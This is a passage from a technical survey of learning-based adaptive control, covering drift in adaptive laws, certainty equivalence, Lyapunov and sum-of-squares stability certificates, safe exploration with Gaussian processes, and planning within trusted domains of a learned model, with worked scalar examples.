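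Drift is harder to prevent. The update law multiplies the output error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a nonzero average, so its integral grows steadily. In the fourth simulation, the output seems to settle into a small, regular oscillation while k_y moves towards the limit. A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. Rohrs and colleagues find that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

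They concluded in 1983 that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. In the 1985 journal version, which had the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues limited this judgement to the algorithms as presented in the literature, and recommended a known stable backup controller or some other safety net. Karl Åström, a pioneer of adaptive control, explained the drift in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. When the command is constant, the adapted gains have a line of equilibria, and disturbances push them along it. In the example, every pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the correct steady output, so one cannot tell from the data whether a pair is safe or dangerous.

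### Repairs to the update law

One remedy is to vary the command enough that only one pair of gains fits the data. The adaptive loop then converges exponentially and can tolerate some unmodeled dynamics. Rohrs and colleagues warn that this tolerance may be extremely small. They also point out that the command has to vary at low frequencies, because the commands that destabilized their loop already met the usual definition of sufficient excitation. Åström adds that an engineer can monitor the signals and, when they carry too little information, either inject perturbations or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

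Another remedy is projection, which stops each parameter at the edge of a preset range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded from every starting state and for every command. The result covers plants with one modeled state and a class of unmodeled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. Hussain and colleagues describe most earlier replies as qualitative or local. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, extend the approach to linear plants with several measured states. Because a parameter held at the edge of its range is constant, their proof can analyse the loop there as a linear system.

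Both results are global because the whole plant is linear, including the dynamics that the designer left out of the model. They are weaker than the original theorems because they guarantee that the state stays bounded but not that it converges, and they require the designer to choose the range of the parameters in advance. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), the guarantees are generally no longer global for nonlinear plants with unmodeled dynamics or with limits on the state and input.

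### L1 adaptive control with Gaussian processes

L1 adaptive control separates fast adaptation from the commands that reach the actuator. A low-pass filter removes the high-frequency part of the adaptive input, where unmodeled dynamics do most damage. Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, combine this method with a learned model. They study systems of the form

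ẋ = f(x) + B(x)(u + h(t, x)),

where f and B are known and h is not. Since h enters through the same channel as the input, u = −h would cancel it exactly. Control theorists call such an uncertainty "matched".

One part of the controller steers the known dynamics towards a planned trajectory, and the other compensates for h. Together they keep the state in a tube around that trajectory, and the designer can compute the tube's width before the system runs.

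A Gaussian process then learns h from measurements. The tube exists even if the learned model is inaccurate, because it depends on assumed bounds on h and its derivatives. As the model improves, the controller can narrow the tube and the planner can use the learned dynamics to find better trajectories. Without a learned model, the filter limits how narrow the tube can get, because a filter that passes more of the adaptive input leaves less margin for unmodeled dynamics. Gahlawat and colleagues illustrate the method on simulated planar quadrotors.

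This makes the guarantee independent of the quality of learning, but the guarantee is not global because the bounds on h hold only on a compact set of states. This set can be arbitrarily large but must be bounded. For an error of 0.1x³, the bound is 0.8 for |x| ≤ 2 and 100 for |x| ≤ 10, so a larger domain requires much more from the actuator. The bounds from the Gaussian process also hold only with high probability, and only if h is a sample from a process with a known kernel, the function that encodes how smoothly h varies.

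### Adapting a linear system without prior bounds

Ho and Doyle (2020), in *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge*, remove the prior bounds altogether for a restricted class of linear systems,

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + uₖ + wₖ,

in which every state has its own input. The controller knows neither the matrix A nor any bound on the disturbance w, except that w is bounded.

At each step, the controller solves a linear program to write the current state as a weighted sum of earlier states, using the weights with the smallest total size. It then applies the same weights to the recorded differences u − x⁺. Each difference equals −Ax − w, where x and w are the state and disturbance at that earlier step. The weighted sum is therefore the ideal input −Axₖ plus a weighted sum of old disturbances, which is small when the weights are small.

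For example, suppose a system with a single state follows x⁺ = 3x + u + w, with |w| at most 0.1, and starts at x = 1 with no data. The first input is zero, so the state jumps to about 3. The controller then scales up its one useful observation threefold to choose the next input, which brings the state to within about 0.41 of zero. From then on it can scale down from the observation at x = 3, and the state stays within 0.2 of zero.

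The data from a large jump thus prevent similar jumps later. Ho and Doyle prove that any trajectory contains only finitely many "unstable transitions", steps on which the state grows by more than a fixed amount. The state and input remain bounded, and after a finite time they converge exponentially to a bounded set.

The guarantee holds from every starting state because A is the same everywhere, so an observation at one state also applies, scaled in proportion, to every multiple of that state. The guarantee does not limit the size of the first jump in advance. With a coefficient of 1,000 instead of 3, the state would reach 1,000 before the controller corrected it. Requiring one input per state also excludes many machines, such as a cart that balances a pole with a single motor.

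### Why a linear model holds far from its data

In a linear system, doubling the state and input doubles the next state. Data from |x| ≤ 1 therefore determine what happens at x = 1,000, up to the error in the fitted coefficients. The resulting prediction error grows only in proportion to the state. Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the model has 1.1 in place of 1.2. The controller u = −0.6x gives x⁺ = 0.5x in the model and x⁺ = 0.6x in the true system. The model error is 0.1|x| and the controller's margin is 0.5|x|, so their ratio is one fifth at every nonzero state. With the cubic error of the earlier example, the ratio grew as x² and reached one at |x| = √5.

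Linearity is a strong assumption, however. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* notes that most linear models in adaptive control are approximations about an operating point. Every actuator also has a limit. If |u| cannot exceed 1, no controller can bring the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u back from a state beyond 5, because even the strongest input leaves the next state farther from zero.

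### What a wrong coefficient costs

When the true system is linear and the cost is quadratic, theorists can also calculate how much performance a model error costs. Let the cost be the sum of x² + u² over all steps. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u, the lowest possible cost from x is px², where p solves

p = 1 + 1.44p/(1 + p).

The positive solution is p = 1.952, and the optimal controller is u = −0.794x. An engineer who does not know the coefficient can fit it, treat the fitted value as correct and solve the same equation. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence.

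| Coefficient in the model | Resulting controller | Cost on the true system from x = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | u = −0.794x | 1.952 | 0 |
| 1.15 | u = −0.748x | 1.960 | 0.008 |
| 1.10 | u = −0.703x | 1.984 | 0.032 |
| 1.00 | u = −0.618x | 2.090 | 0.138 |

Halving the coefficient error from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the loss to about a quarter. The gain error is roughly proportional to the coefficient error, and because the cost curve is flat at the optimal gain, a small gain error has no first-order effect on the cost.

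*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, for linear systems with many states, the loss grows with the square of the parameter error, whether the controller measures the full state or has only noisy partial measurements. An earlier method that explicitly allowed for model uncertainty had a loss bound that grew linearly with the error, which is worse when the error is small.

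The quadratic rule applies only to errors small enough that the controller stabilizes the true system. In the example, a model coefficient below about 0.39 gives a gain below 0.2, so the true loop diverges and the control objective becomes infinite. The engineer therefore needs reasonably good data before certainty equivalence is safe. Ho and Doyle make the same criticism of recent learning methods for linear-quadratic control, whose stability guarantees require small initial uncertainty in the dynamics.

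### Regret while learning

The theorem about certainty equivalence assumes that the engineer collects data first and then fixes the controller. Regret measures the performance of a learner that must do the task while it collects data. It equals the total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost per step of the best controller for the true system. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, report that the best possible regret grows as √T and that certainty equivalence attains this rate. The excess cost per step then falls as 1/√T, so making the run a hundred times as long cuts it to a tenth.

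A rough calculation explains the rate. Suppose the learner adds random inputs of variance s to obtain informative data. Over T steps, these inputs add about sT to the loss. The squared error of the fitted coefficients falls to about 1/(sT). This error adds a loss proportional to its size at each step, or about 1/s over T steps. The sum sT + 1/s is smallest at s = 1/√T, where both terms equal √T.

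If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the second term would be √(T/s), and the best balance would give a rate of T^(2/3). According to Tsiamis and colleagues, Dean and colleagues proved this rate in 2018 for a robust adaptive method.

These are among the strongest performance guarantees in learning-based control, because they compare a learned controller with the best one for the true system. They hold only when the true system is linear, and many of the algorithms need a stabilizing controller to start from. The constants in front of √T can grow exponentially with the number of states.

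### An error smaller than the margin at every state

For a nonlinear system, a global proof has to show that the model error is smaller than the controller's margin at every state, however far away. The scalar example x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1x³ + u shows how demanding this is. Suppose the engineer learns most of the cubic term and fits the model 1.2x + 0.09x³ + u. The controller u = −0.7x − 0.09x³ makes the model's loop x⁺ = 0.5x, and the real loop is

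x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.01x³.

The region of attraction now ends where 0.01x² = 0.5, at about 7.1 instead of 2.24, so a tenfold reduction in the error extends the limit by a factor of about three. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to about 71, and the limit remains finite for any nonzero error of this sign. An error of the opposite sign is less harmful, but it also leaves a limit because the correction overshoots. With −0.01x³, the loop converges only from starts within about 12.2.

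Better data therefore enlarge the region but do not make it global unless the designer knows something about the error at large states. A weaker global result is possible if the error has a bound that holds everywhere, but the cubic error has no such bound. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) shows that in a contracting system, the distance between the real and target trajectories eventually stays within a limit proportional to the learning error.

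### Training against a stable surrogate

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, base a training method on the comparison between error and margin. They assume known dynamics and learn only the controller and the Lyapunov function V. The structure of the network for V ensures that V is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere and grows at least quadratically, so they only have to establish the decrease condition.

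The controller combines linear feedback with a nonlinear correction that switches on where linear feedback alone would not lower V fast enough. Training uses an artificial closed loop called the surrogate. At each state, the algorithm checks whether V falls at the required rate along the real direction of motion. If it doesn't, the algorithm subtracts just enough motion along the gradient of V to restore that rate. The surrogate is therefore globally asymptotically stable whatever the network's parameters are.

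Let ω(x) be the required speed of motion down the gradient of V, and e(x) the size of the correction that produced the surrogate. The real loop satisfies

V̇ ≤ −‖∇V(x)‖ (ω(x) − e(x)).

If e(x) < ω(x) at every state outside some ball around the target, V decreases there and every trajectory enters the ball. If the ball is small enough, the linear part of the controller ensures convergence inside it, and the real loop is then globally asymptotically stable.

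Because of how the algorithm constructs e, the condition e(x) < ω(x) is equivalent to V̇ < 0. The theorem therefore doesn't make the property any easier to check. In practice, it provides a smooth quantity for training to reduce, without requiring a known Lyapunov function at the start.

Pauli and Barreau test the method on two systems with two states each. They train five controllers per system on a square region and simulate each from 12 starts inside the square and 12 farther out. On a system with a destabilizing cubic term, a standard linear controller converges from 4 starts in each group, while the learned controllers converge from all 24. Other controllers based on Lyapunov functions do equally well. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, the learned controllers also converge from every start, but requiring a fast decrease can produce very large inputs. One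 version settles in 6.0 seconds with a peak input of about 8,600, while a version with a weaker decrease requirement far from the target takes 12.6 seconds and peaks at 28.7.

These simulations do not establish global stability. Pauli and Barreau check the decrease condition on a grid over the training region, where they find violations only near the target, but do not verify it formally. Outside that region, their only evidence is the simulated trajectories. A designer using a learned model of the dynamics would also have to keep the sum of e(x) and the model error below ω(x) at every state outside the ball.

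### Checking every state with semidefinite programming

A grid can miss a violation between its points and cannot extend to infinity. Polynomials offer a way round both problems, because an expression that is a sum of squares cannot be negative anywhere. In the scalar model x⁺ = 0.5x with V = x², each step lowers V by 0.75x², which is a square, so the proof covers every state at once. On the original real loop, with the full cubic error, the decrease is

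V(x) − V(x⁺) = x²(0.75 − 0.1x² − 0.01x⁴).

This expression is negative beyond √5, so it cannot be a sum of squares. For larger systems, a computer searches for V and the squares together. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimization over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues, and efficient solvers exist for it.

Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, apply this idea to neural-network controllers by describing each neuron with polynomial conditions. A common type of neuron outputs y = max(0, v), where v is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It satisfies

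y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, and y(y − v) = 0,

and no other value of y does. The conditions therefore describe the neuron exactly. A neuron that uses tanh has no exact polynomial description. Earlier versions of the method enclosed it in a wider set of possible outputs, and the certificate then had to cover behaviour that the network could never produce. Detailleur and colleagues introduce substitutes for tanh and another common function that keep their main properties and have exact descriptions. They also extend the method to recurrent equilibrium networks, the family behind the Youla-REN.

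If the program finds a V that works for all states, that V certifies global stability for the loop it analysed. A failed search is inconclusive, since a valid V may lie outside the chosen family of functions, or the expression may be nonnegative without being a sum of squares. Deciding stability is computationally hard in general, even for a controller with a single neuron. The method also requires known polynomial dynamics. If the polynomial was fitted to data, the certificate applies only to the fitted model, and the engineer still has to bound the model's error at every state.

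### Learned models that are stable by design

Some researchers build stability into the learned model of the dynamics. Pauli and Barreau trace their surrogate to Kolter and Manek (2019), who trained a neural network and a Lyapunov function together and corrected the network's predictions so that the function always decreased. Min and colleagues (2023) trained a controller jointly with both. Harting and colleagues (2026) built models whose region of attraction is exactly a level set of the learned Lyapunov function.

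Such a model does not make the real system stable, but it is useful when the engineer already knows that the system is stable, because the model will not drift or diverge in long simulations.

If the real system diverges from some states, a model constrained to be stable from every state will be wrong there, and more data cannot correct it. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.1x³ moves from x = 2.5 to 2.81. A model that must lower V = x² at every step has to predict a next state smaller than 2.5 in magnitude, so its error there is at least 0.31 however many measurements the engineer adds.

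## Certifying a limited region and enlarging it

A proof of global stability requires the model error to stay below the controller's margin at every state, including unmeasured ones. Many researchers instead prove convergence on a region where the data support the proof, run the system only there, and use the new measurements to extend the proof to a larger region.

### Extending a region with each measurement

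In the scalar example with u = −0.7x, the real loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + e(x), and the controller's margin is 0.5|x|. The engineer does not know that the error is e(x) = 0.1x³.

Suppose the engineer has measured the error without noise for all |x| ≤ 1 and knows that its slope is never more than 1.5 on the states of interest. The error at x = 1 is 0.1, so at a larger x it is at most 0.1 + 1.5(x − 1). This bound stays below 0.5x up to x = 1.4, and the same argument works for negative x. The loop therefore converges from every start with |x| < 1.4, including states outside the measured range.

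The engineer can now run the system anywhere in this region, measure the error up to its edge and repeat the calculation.

| Round | Measured up to | Error at that point | Convergence proven up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.274 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.608 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 2.13 | 0.966 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 2.23 | 1.107 | 2.236 |

The certified region approaches the true limit of √5 but never passes it. Its growth depends on the slope bound. With a bound of 3, the engineer would need five rounds instead of two to get past 1.8. With a bound of 1, which is too low for states beyond 1.83, the second round would certify starts up to 2.43, even though some of them diverge.

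### Gaussian-process models of the error

Most methods of this kind use a statistical model of the error, usually a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown error at each state as a random variable and assumes that the errors at any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance of the errors at two states. It is typically large for nearby states and small for distant ones. After n measurements, the prediction at a state x has mean and variance

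μₙ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ(Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹yₙ,

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ(Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹kₙ(x).

Here yₙ lists the measured errors and λ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The matrix Kₙ holds the kernel values between measured states, and the vector kₙ(x) holds those between x and the measured states.

Suppose a model uses the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and has a single noise-free measurement, an error of 0.1 at x = 1. At x = 1.5, it predicts an error of 0.088 with a standard deviation of 0.47. At x = 3, it predicts 0.014 with a standard deviation of 0.99, close to the value of 1 before any data. With this kernel, the uncertainty grows with distance from the data and then levels off. The true error at x = 3 is 2.7, well outside two standard deviations, so the guarantee depends on a kernel that suits the true error.

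The variance formula does not contain the measured values yₙ. For a fixed kernel, the uncertainty therefore depends only on where the engineer measured, and a surprising measurement doesn't increase it.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to certify a fixed controller in continuous time. The rate of change of the Lyapunov function V, written V̇, is the gradient of V times the sum of the known dynamics and the unknown error. Because V̇ is linear in the error, it is also normally distributed at every state, with a mean and standard deviation that follow from those of the error. The method finds the largest level set on which the upper confidence bound on V̇ is negative, takes a measurement at the most uncertain state in that set, and repeats.

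### Safe model-based reinforcement learning

The 2017 algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues also changes the controller as it learns. It works in discrete time and starts from a prior model, a Lyapunov function V, and an initial policy that stabilizes the real system in some small set around the target. The engineer might design that policy from the prior model.

Let μ(x, u) be the predicted next state and σ(x, u) its uncertainty. The method assumes that the true next state lies within βσ(x, u) of the prediction, where the factor β sets the width of the confidence interval. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then the value of V at the next state is at most

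U(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u).

If U(x, π(x)) < V(x) at every state of a level set other than the target, the set lies inside the region of attraction. A computer can only check finitely many states, so the algorithm uses a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point, it requires the larger decrease

U(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Lτ, where L = L_V L_f (1 + L_π) + L_V.

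L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. The extra term accounts for the states between grid points. Moving a distance τ from a grid point changes V(x) by at most L_V τ. It also changes the input by at most L_π τ and the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π)τ, so V at the next state changes by at most L_V L_f (1 + L_π)τ.

This extra requirement can be large. In the scalar example with V = x² on |x| ≤ 2, L is about 20.3, so a grid with τ = 0.01 requires V to fall by about 0.2 at every grid point. Even with a perfect model, V falls by less than this when |x| is below about 0.53, because V itself is small there. The algorithm assumes that the initial safe set is stable, which avoids the problem if that set is large enough.

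Each round of the idealized algorithm has four steps:

1. It chooses the policy π and the level c that give the largest level set {V(x) ≤ c} on which every grid point meets the decrease condition.
2. It lists the safe experiments, which are the pairs of a state x in this level set and an input u with U(x, u) ≤ c.
3. It drives the system to the pair with the widest confidence interval and measures the next state.
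4. It updates the Gaussian process with the measurement.

An experiment is safe as long as the next state is inside the level set, because the certified policy can bring the system back to the target from anywhere in that set. The experiment doesn't have to lower V, so the algorithm can try inputs that its policy would never produce.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues gives three guarantees that hold jointly in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified level set lies inside the true region of attraction. No experiment takes the system out of that region. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has found every safe experiment that an idealized explorer could find. This explorer starts from the same safe set, knows the Lipschitz constants, and can learn the next value of V within its safe set to a chosen accuracy ε.

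The theorem assumes a deterministic system, which rules out persistent disturbances such as wind, but it allows noisy measurements. The dynamics and the policies must be Lipschitz continuous, because otherwise a small change in the policy could completely change the loop's behaviour.

The two safety claims hold for any statistical model whose intervals contain the true dynamics everywhere at once with probability 1 − δ. The exploration claim also assumes that the error has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, which limits how irregular the error can be, and that the explorer can reach every state in the certified region. Even then, the algorithm finds only the largest region that the given Lyapunov function can certify.

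The proof inside the level set is the same as in the global methods, with V falling at every state except the target. As in region avoidance, the system has to stay inside a boundary, but here the boundary depends on the controller and actuator as well as the data. The certified region can include uncertain states if the controller's margin there is larger than the uncertainty, as it was between 1 and 1.4 in the scalar example, and may exclude a state where the model is perfect if the actuator is too weak to lower V.

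### From the theorem to the simulated pendulum

Finding the policy with the largest level set is computationally intractable, so the practical version of the algorithm uses gradient descent to reduce an estimated long-term cost, with a penalty wherever V might not fall fast enough. It then computes the largest certified level set for the resulting policy. If the region has shrunk, the engineer can return to the previous policy, which is still safe. This version keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration.

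Berkenkamp and colleagues first illustrate the method on a system with one state, where limits on the input make large states unstable. The initial policy has a small certified region. After 30 evaluations, the algorithm reaches the largest safe set without testing an unsafe combination of state and input.

Their main experiment is a simulated inverted pendulum. Its torque is limited, so it must fall once it leans beyond a certain angle. The prior model is linear, assumes too small a mass and ignores friction, so the policy designed from it pushes too weakly and works only near the upright position. The new policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

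The estimated long-term cost also serves as the Lyapunov function. A discounted cost does not always decrease along a trajectory, but the grid check would detect where it doesn't and certify a smaller region. After 50 data points, the certified region is larger than the initial one and lies inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum returns to upright much better than under the initial policy and never falls during learning. The researchers plot the two regions but don't give their areas.

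Berkenkamp and colleagues consider the theorem's intervals conservative, so they set β = 2 in the experiment instead, which gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states together. The simulation is therefore evidence that the method can work with narrower intervals, but the theorem's probabilistic guarantee does not apply to it. Checking a grid also becomes impractical as the number of states grows.

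### A nominal model for safety and a learned model for cost

At each step, a model predictive controller plans a short sequence of inputs from the current state and applies only the first one. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses a learned model to calculate the cost of a plan and a fixed linear model to check its safety.

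The true system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x, u), where the designer knows A and B. The error g lies in a known bounded set W for all allowed states and inputs. The controller computes two predictions for each candidate plan:

- The learned model includes an estimate of g from data, and the controller uses its prediction to find the plan with the lowest cost.
- The nominal model leaves g out, and its prediction must satisfy constraints that allow for the worst error in W at every step.

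In the scalar example with the limit |x| ≤ 2, the error is at most 0.8. Under the feedback u = −0.7x, the gap between the planned and actual states is at most 0.8 after one step. Each later step halves the existing gap and adds at most 0.8, so the gap is at most 1.2 after two steps and 1.4 after three, and the bound approaches 1.6. The nominal plan must therefore stay within 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 of the target after one, two and three steps, and eventually within 0.4.

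If the limit were √5, the eventual gap would also be √5, leaving no room for a long plan. The real loop converges from every start inside that limit, but the calculation uses the largest error everywhere, even near the target, where the actual error is tiny.

The end of each plan must lie in a terminal set that the base feedback law can keep invariant under every error in W. This makes the guarantee recursive, because at the next step the controller can shift the old plan forward by one step and append the base feedback. The actual error moves the shifted plan, but only by an amount that the tightened constraints already allow for.

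Aswani and colleagues prove that if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step and the state never violates its limits, whatever the quality of the learned model. Here "stable" means that the state stays within bounds. They also prove that the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target if the cost is strictly convex, the nominal loop has a Lyapunov function and the learned correction is small enough.

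The researchers tested this separation on a real quadrotor, where an estimator learned corrections to the matrices A and B. They made the estimator unstable so that it would learn a bad model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing. They do not report how many flights they made in this test. With normal learning, the quadrotor settled faster after a command and overshot less than under predictive control with the linear model alone. It also caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

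In a simulation, the learning controller brought a jet-engine compressor to its operating point faster than linear predictive control and performed as well as a controller that used the true nonlinear model. However, the designers calculated the error bound from the true equations and added a safety margin they chose themselves. An engineer who does not know the equations would have to estimate the bound another way.

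This design does not enlarge its safe region as data arrive. The controller could use the better model to relax its constraints, but Aswani and colleagues leave them unchanged in case the learned model is wrong.

### Plans that end in a safe set

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the learned model in the safety check. The paper assumes the designer already has a backup controller and a safe set that the real system never leaves under that controller. The main controller may take the system outside this set if it has a plan that leads back.

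To check a plan, the algorithm computes a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the real state at each future step. It starts from the current state, which is known exactly. At each step, it moves the ellipsoid according to a linear approximation of the prior model and shifts it by the Gaussian process's mean prediction of the model error. It then enlarges the ellipsoid to cover the confidence interval, the linearization error and the variation of the model error across the ellipsoid. Feedback in the plan keeps the ellipsoids smaller, because later inputs can correct earlier deviations.

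A plan is acceptable if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the safe set. The controller applies the first input and tries to find a new plan. If it cannot find one, it continues with the old plan and switches to the backup controller once the system reaches the safe set.

Koller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system always satisfies its constraints, but they do not prove that it converges to a target. The controller always has a plan for returning to the safe set, but it may keep replacing that plan with a new one, so the system can stay outside the set indefinitely.

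In their simulations, the controller explores the dynamics of an inverted pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe set. They compare how much information about the model error the controller collects with plans of one to five steps. Four-step plans work best, both when the simulator can restart at any state and when it runs continuously for 200 steps. With one-step plans, the pendulum can go only one step outside the safe set. With five-step plans, the last ellipsoid is often too large to fit inside the safe set, which makes the controller too cautious. The experiments use β = 2 instead of the interval from the theorem.

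A short return plan is a poor guide to long-term cost, so the researchers add a separate performance plan that shares its first input with the return plan. With this addition, the controller collected more information for every plan length except one step.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of why the two plans should be computed together. A state moves along the integers by −1, 0 or +1, and negative states are forbidden. The cost is −2 at state −1, −1 at state 1 and zero elsewhere. From state 0, a planner that ignores the constraint would move to −1. If a separate safety mechanism replaces this move with the nearest safe input, the state stays at 0 forever. A joint planner that looks one step ahead moves to 1, the best safe state.

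Sharing only the first input doesn't always solve the problem. With a longer horizon, waiting at 0 may still be optimal for the performance plan, because the plan can include a forbidden move to −1 later.

The 2019 version also relaxes the assumption about the safe set. Under the backup controller, the system may leave this set as long as it still satisfies the constraints.

| Design | Use of the learned model | Guarantee | Effect of new data on safe operation |
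|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | Cost and stability check | Convergence from the certified level set, with high probability | The level set can grow |
| Aswani and colleagues | Cost only | Constraints always hold if the error bound is right; convergence to a neighbourhood under further conditions | None |
| Koller and colleagues | Cost and safety check | Constraints always hold, with high probability | More plans can pass the check, but the terminal set stays fixed |

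### Neural Lyapunov functions

The size of a certified region also depends on the Lyapunov function. For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³, ẏ = −y converges to the origin from every starting point with |x| < 1 and any y. The function V = x² + y² certifies only the disc of radius 1 around the origin. With V = x² + y²/100, the same method certifies, without new data, an ellipse that extends to |y| = 10 and has ten times the area.

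Some researchers therefore train a neural network to find a function that certifies a large region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use

V(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(0)‖² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a neural network with one hidden layer and P is a positive definite matrix. As in Pauli and Barreau's method, the form of V leaves only the decrease condition for training to establish.

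Many earlier methods penalize each violation of the decrease condition and look for the largest level set afterwards. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos instead train the network to maximize the number of grid points in the certified level set. A point counts only if V decreases there and at every grid point where V has an equal or smaller value. If they sort 1,000 points by V and the first violation is at position 400, the count is 399, even if the remaining 600 satisfy the condition. A violation near the target therefore lowers the count much more than one far away. The count changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth approximation during training.

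Pauli and Barreau (2026) used only a grid check, but Bechihi and Kapnopoulos follow training with formal verification, using the solver dReal to search for states where the decrease condition fails. The level set must also close inside the region they check, because otherwise a trajectory could leave that region while V was still decreasing.

Very close to the target, both V and its rate of change are so small that rounding errors can give the wrong sign. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos handle this neighbourhood separately, choosing P from bounds on the dynamics and the network so that V strictly decreases there. They report that their method is significantly less conservative than traditional Lyapunov methods on benchmark nonlinear systems.

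Their certificate assumes that the dynamics are known. For a learned continuous-time model f̂ with error at most ē(x), the solver would have to verify the stronger condition

∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ ē(x) < 0

at every state in the level set except the target. The error bound must shrink to zero at the target, or the condition will fail nearby and the certificate will show convergence only to a neighbourhood. Training could then look for a V that decreases quickly where ē(x) is large, so that the certified region covers more of the states where the model is uncertain.

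## Planning that avoids regions where the model is unreliable

A certified region must contain every state from which the loop has to converge. A robot arm moving parts from a table to a shelf, however, needs only one route that it can follow reliably. Region avoidance means searching for such a route only among states and inputs where the learned model is accurate.

### The case for avoidance

Most tasks use a small part of the state space, and data can never cover the whole space. For an arm with seven joints, a grid with ten values for each joint position and each joint command has 10¹⁴ points. An engineer who collects data only along the routes the arm will take may need just a few thousand points.

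A model's errors also do no harm in regions where the controller doesn't use the model. In the scalar example, a system that stays between −1 and 1 is unaffected by the large errors farther out. A planner that avoids unreliable regions therefore needs an error bound only near the data, where measurements are most informative.

The argument depends on the real system staying close to the planned path. A plan that passes only through states where the model is reliable is of little use if the system drifts out of them, and no such plan exists if every route to the goal crosses an unreliable region. Planners handle these two problems differently, so their guarantees differ.

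### An error bound from nearby data

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) presents LMTD-RRT (short for "learned models in trusted domains"), a planner that uses the distance to the training data to bound the model's error.

Let z = (x, u) be a pair of a state and an input, and let z̄ be a pair in the training data. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the model error e on the domain of interest. Then

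‖e(z)‖ ≤ ‖e(z) − e(z̄)‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖e(z̄)‖.

The last term is the error at a training point, which the engineer has measured. To get one bound for a whole domain D, take the worst case of each term. Let b be the largest distance from any point in D to the nearest training point, and let e_T be the largest error on the training points in D. The error anywhere in D is then at most

ε = Lb + e_T.

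Knuth and colleagues first discard training points with unusually large errors, then define the trusted domain D as the union of balls of radius r around the remaining points, so b is at most r. D therefore also excludes regions where data exist but the model fits them poorly.

In the scalar example, suppose the data densely cover |x| ≤ 1 and all the inputs that a plan might need. With r = 0.2, the trusted domain is |x| < 1.2. The error 0.1x³ has slope 0.3x², which reaches 0.432 at the edge, so L = 0.432. With b = 0.2 and e_T = 0.1, the bound is

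ε = 0.432 × 0.2 + 0.1 ≈ 0.186.

The true maximum error on this domain is 0.173, so the bound is only about 8% too high. An engineer who doesn't know the formula for the error has to estimate L from samples, and the guarantee then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Keeping the plan away from the edge

The real next state may lie up to ε from the model's prediction, so the plan has to stay at least ε from the edge of the trusted domain D. Because D consists of balls of radius r around the training points, the planner can test this with little computation. If a planned pair lies within r − ε of some training point, the ball of radius ε around the pair fits inside the ball of radius r around that point.

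The test requires r to be larger than ε. Since b is at most r,

r − ε ≥ (1 − L)r − e_T,

which is positive if L < 1 and r > e_T/(1 − L). If L is 1 or more, a larger radius can raise the error bound as fast as it adds room, and the algorithm reports failure.

In the scalar example, r − ε is about 0.014, so plans can use states only up to |x| ≈ 1.01, although the trusted domain extends to 1.2. Using larger balls raises this limit slightly, but L grows with the domain, so the limit peaks at about 1.07, with a radius of 0.44, and then falls.

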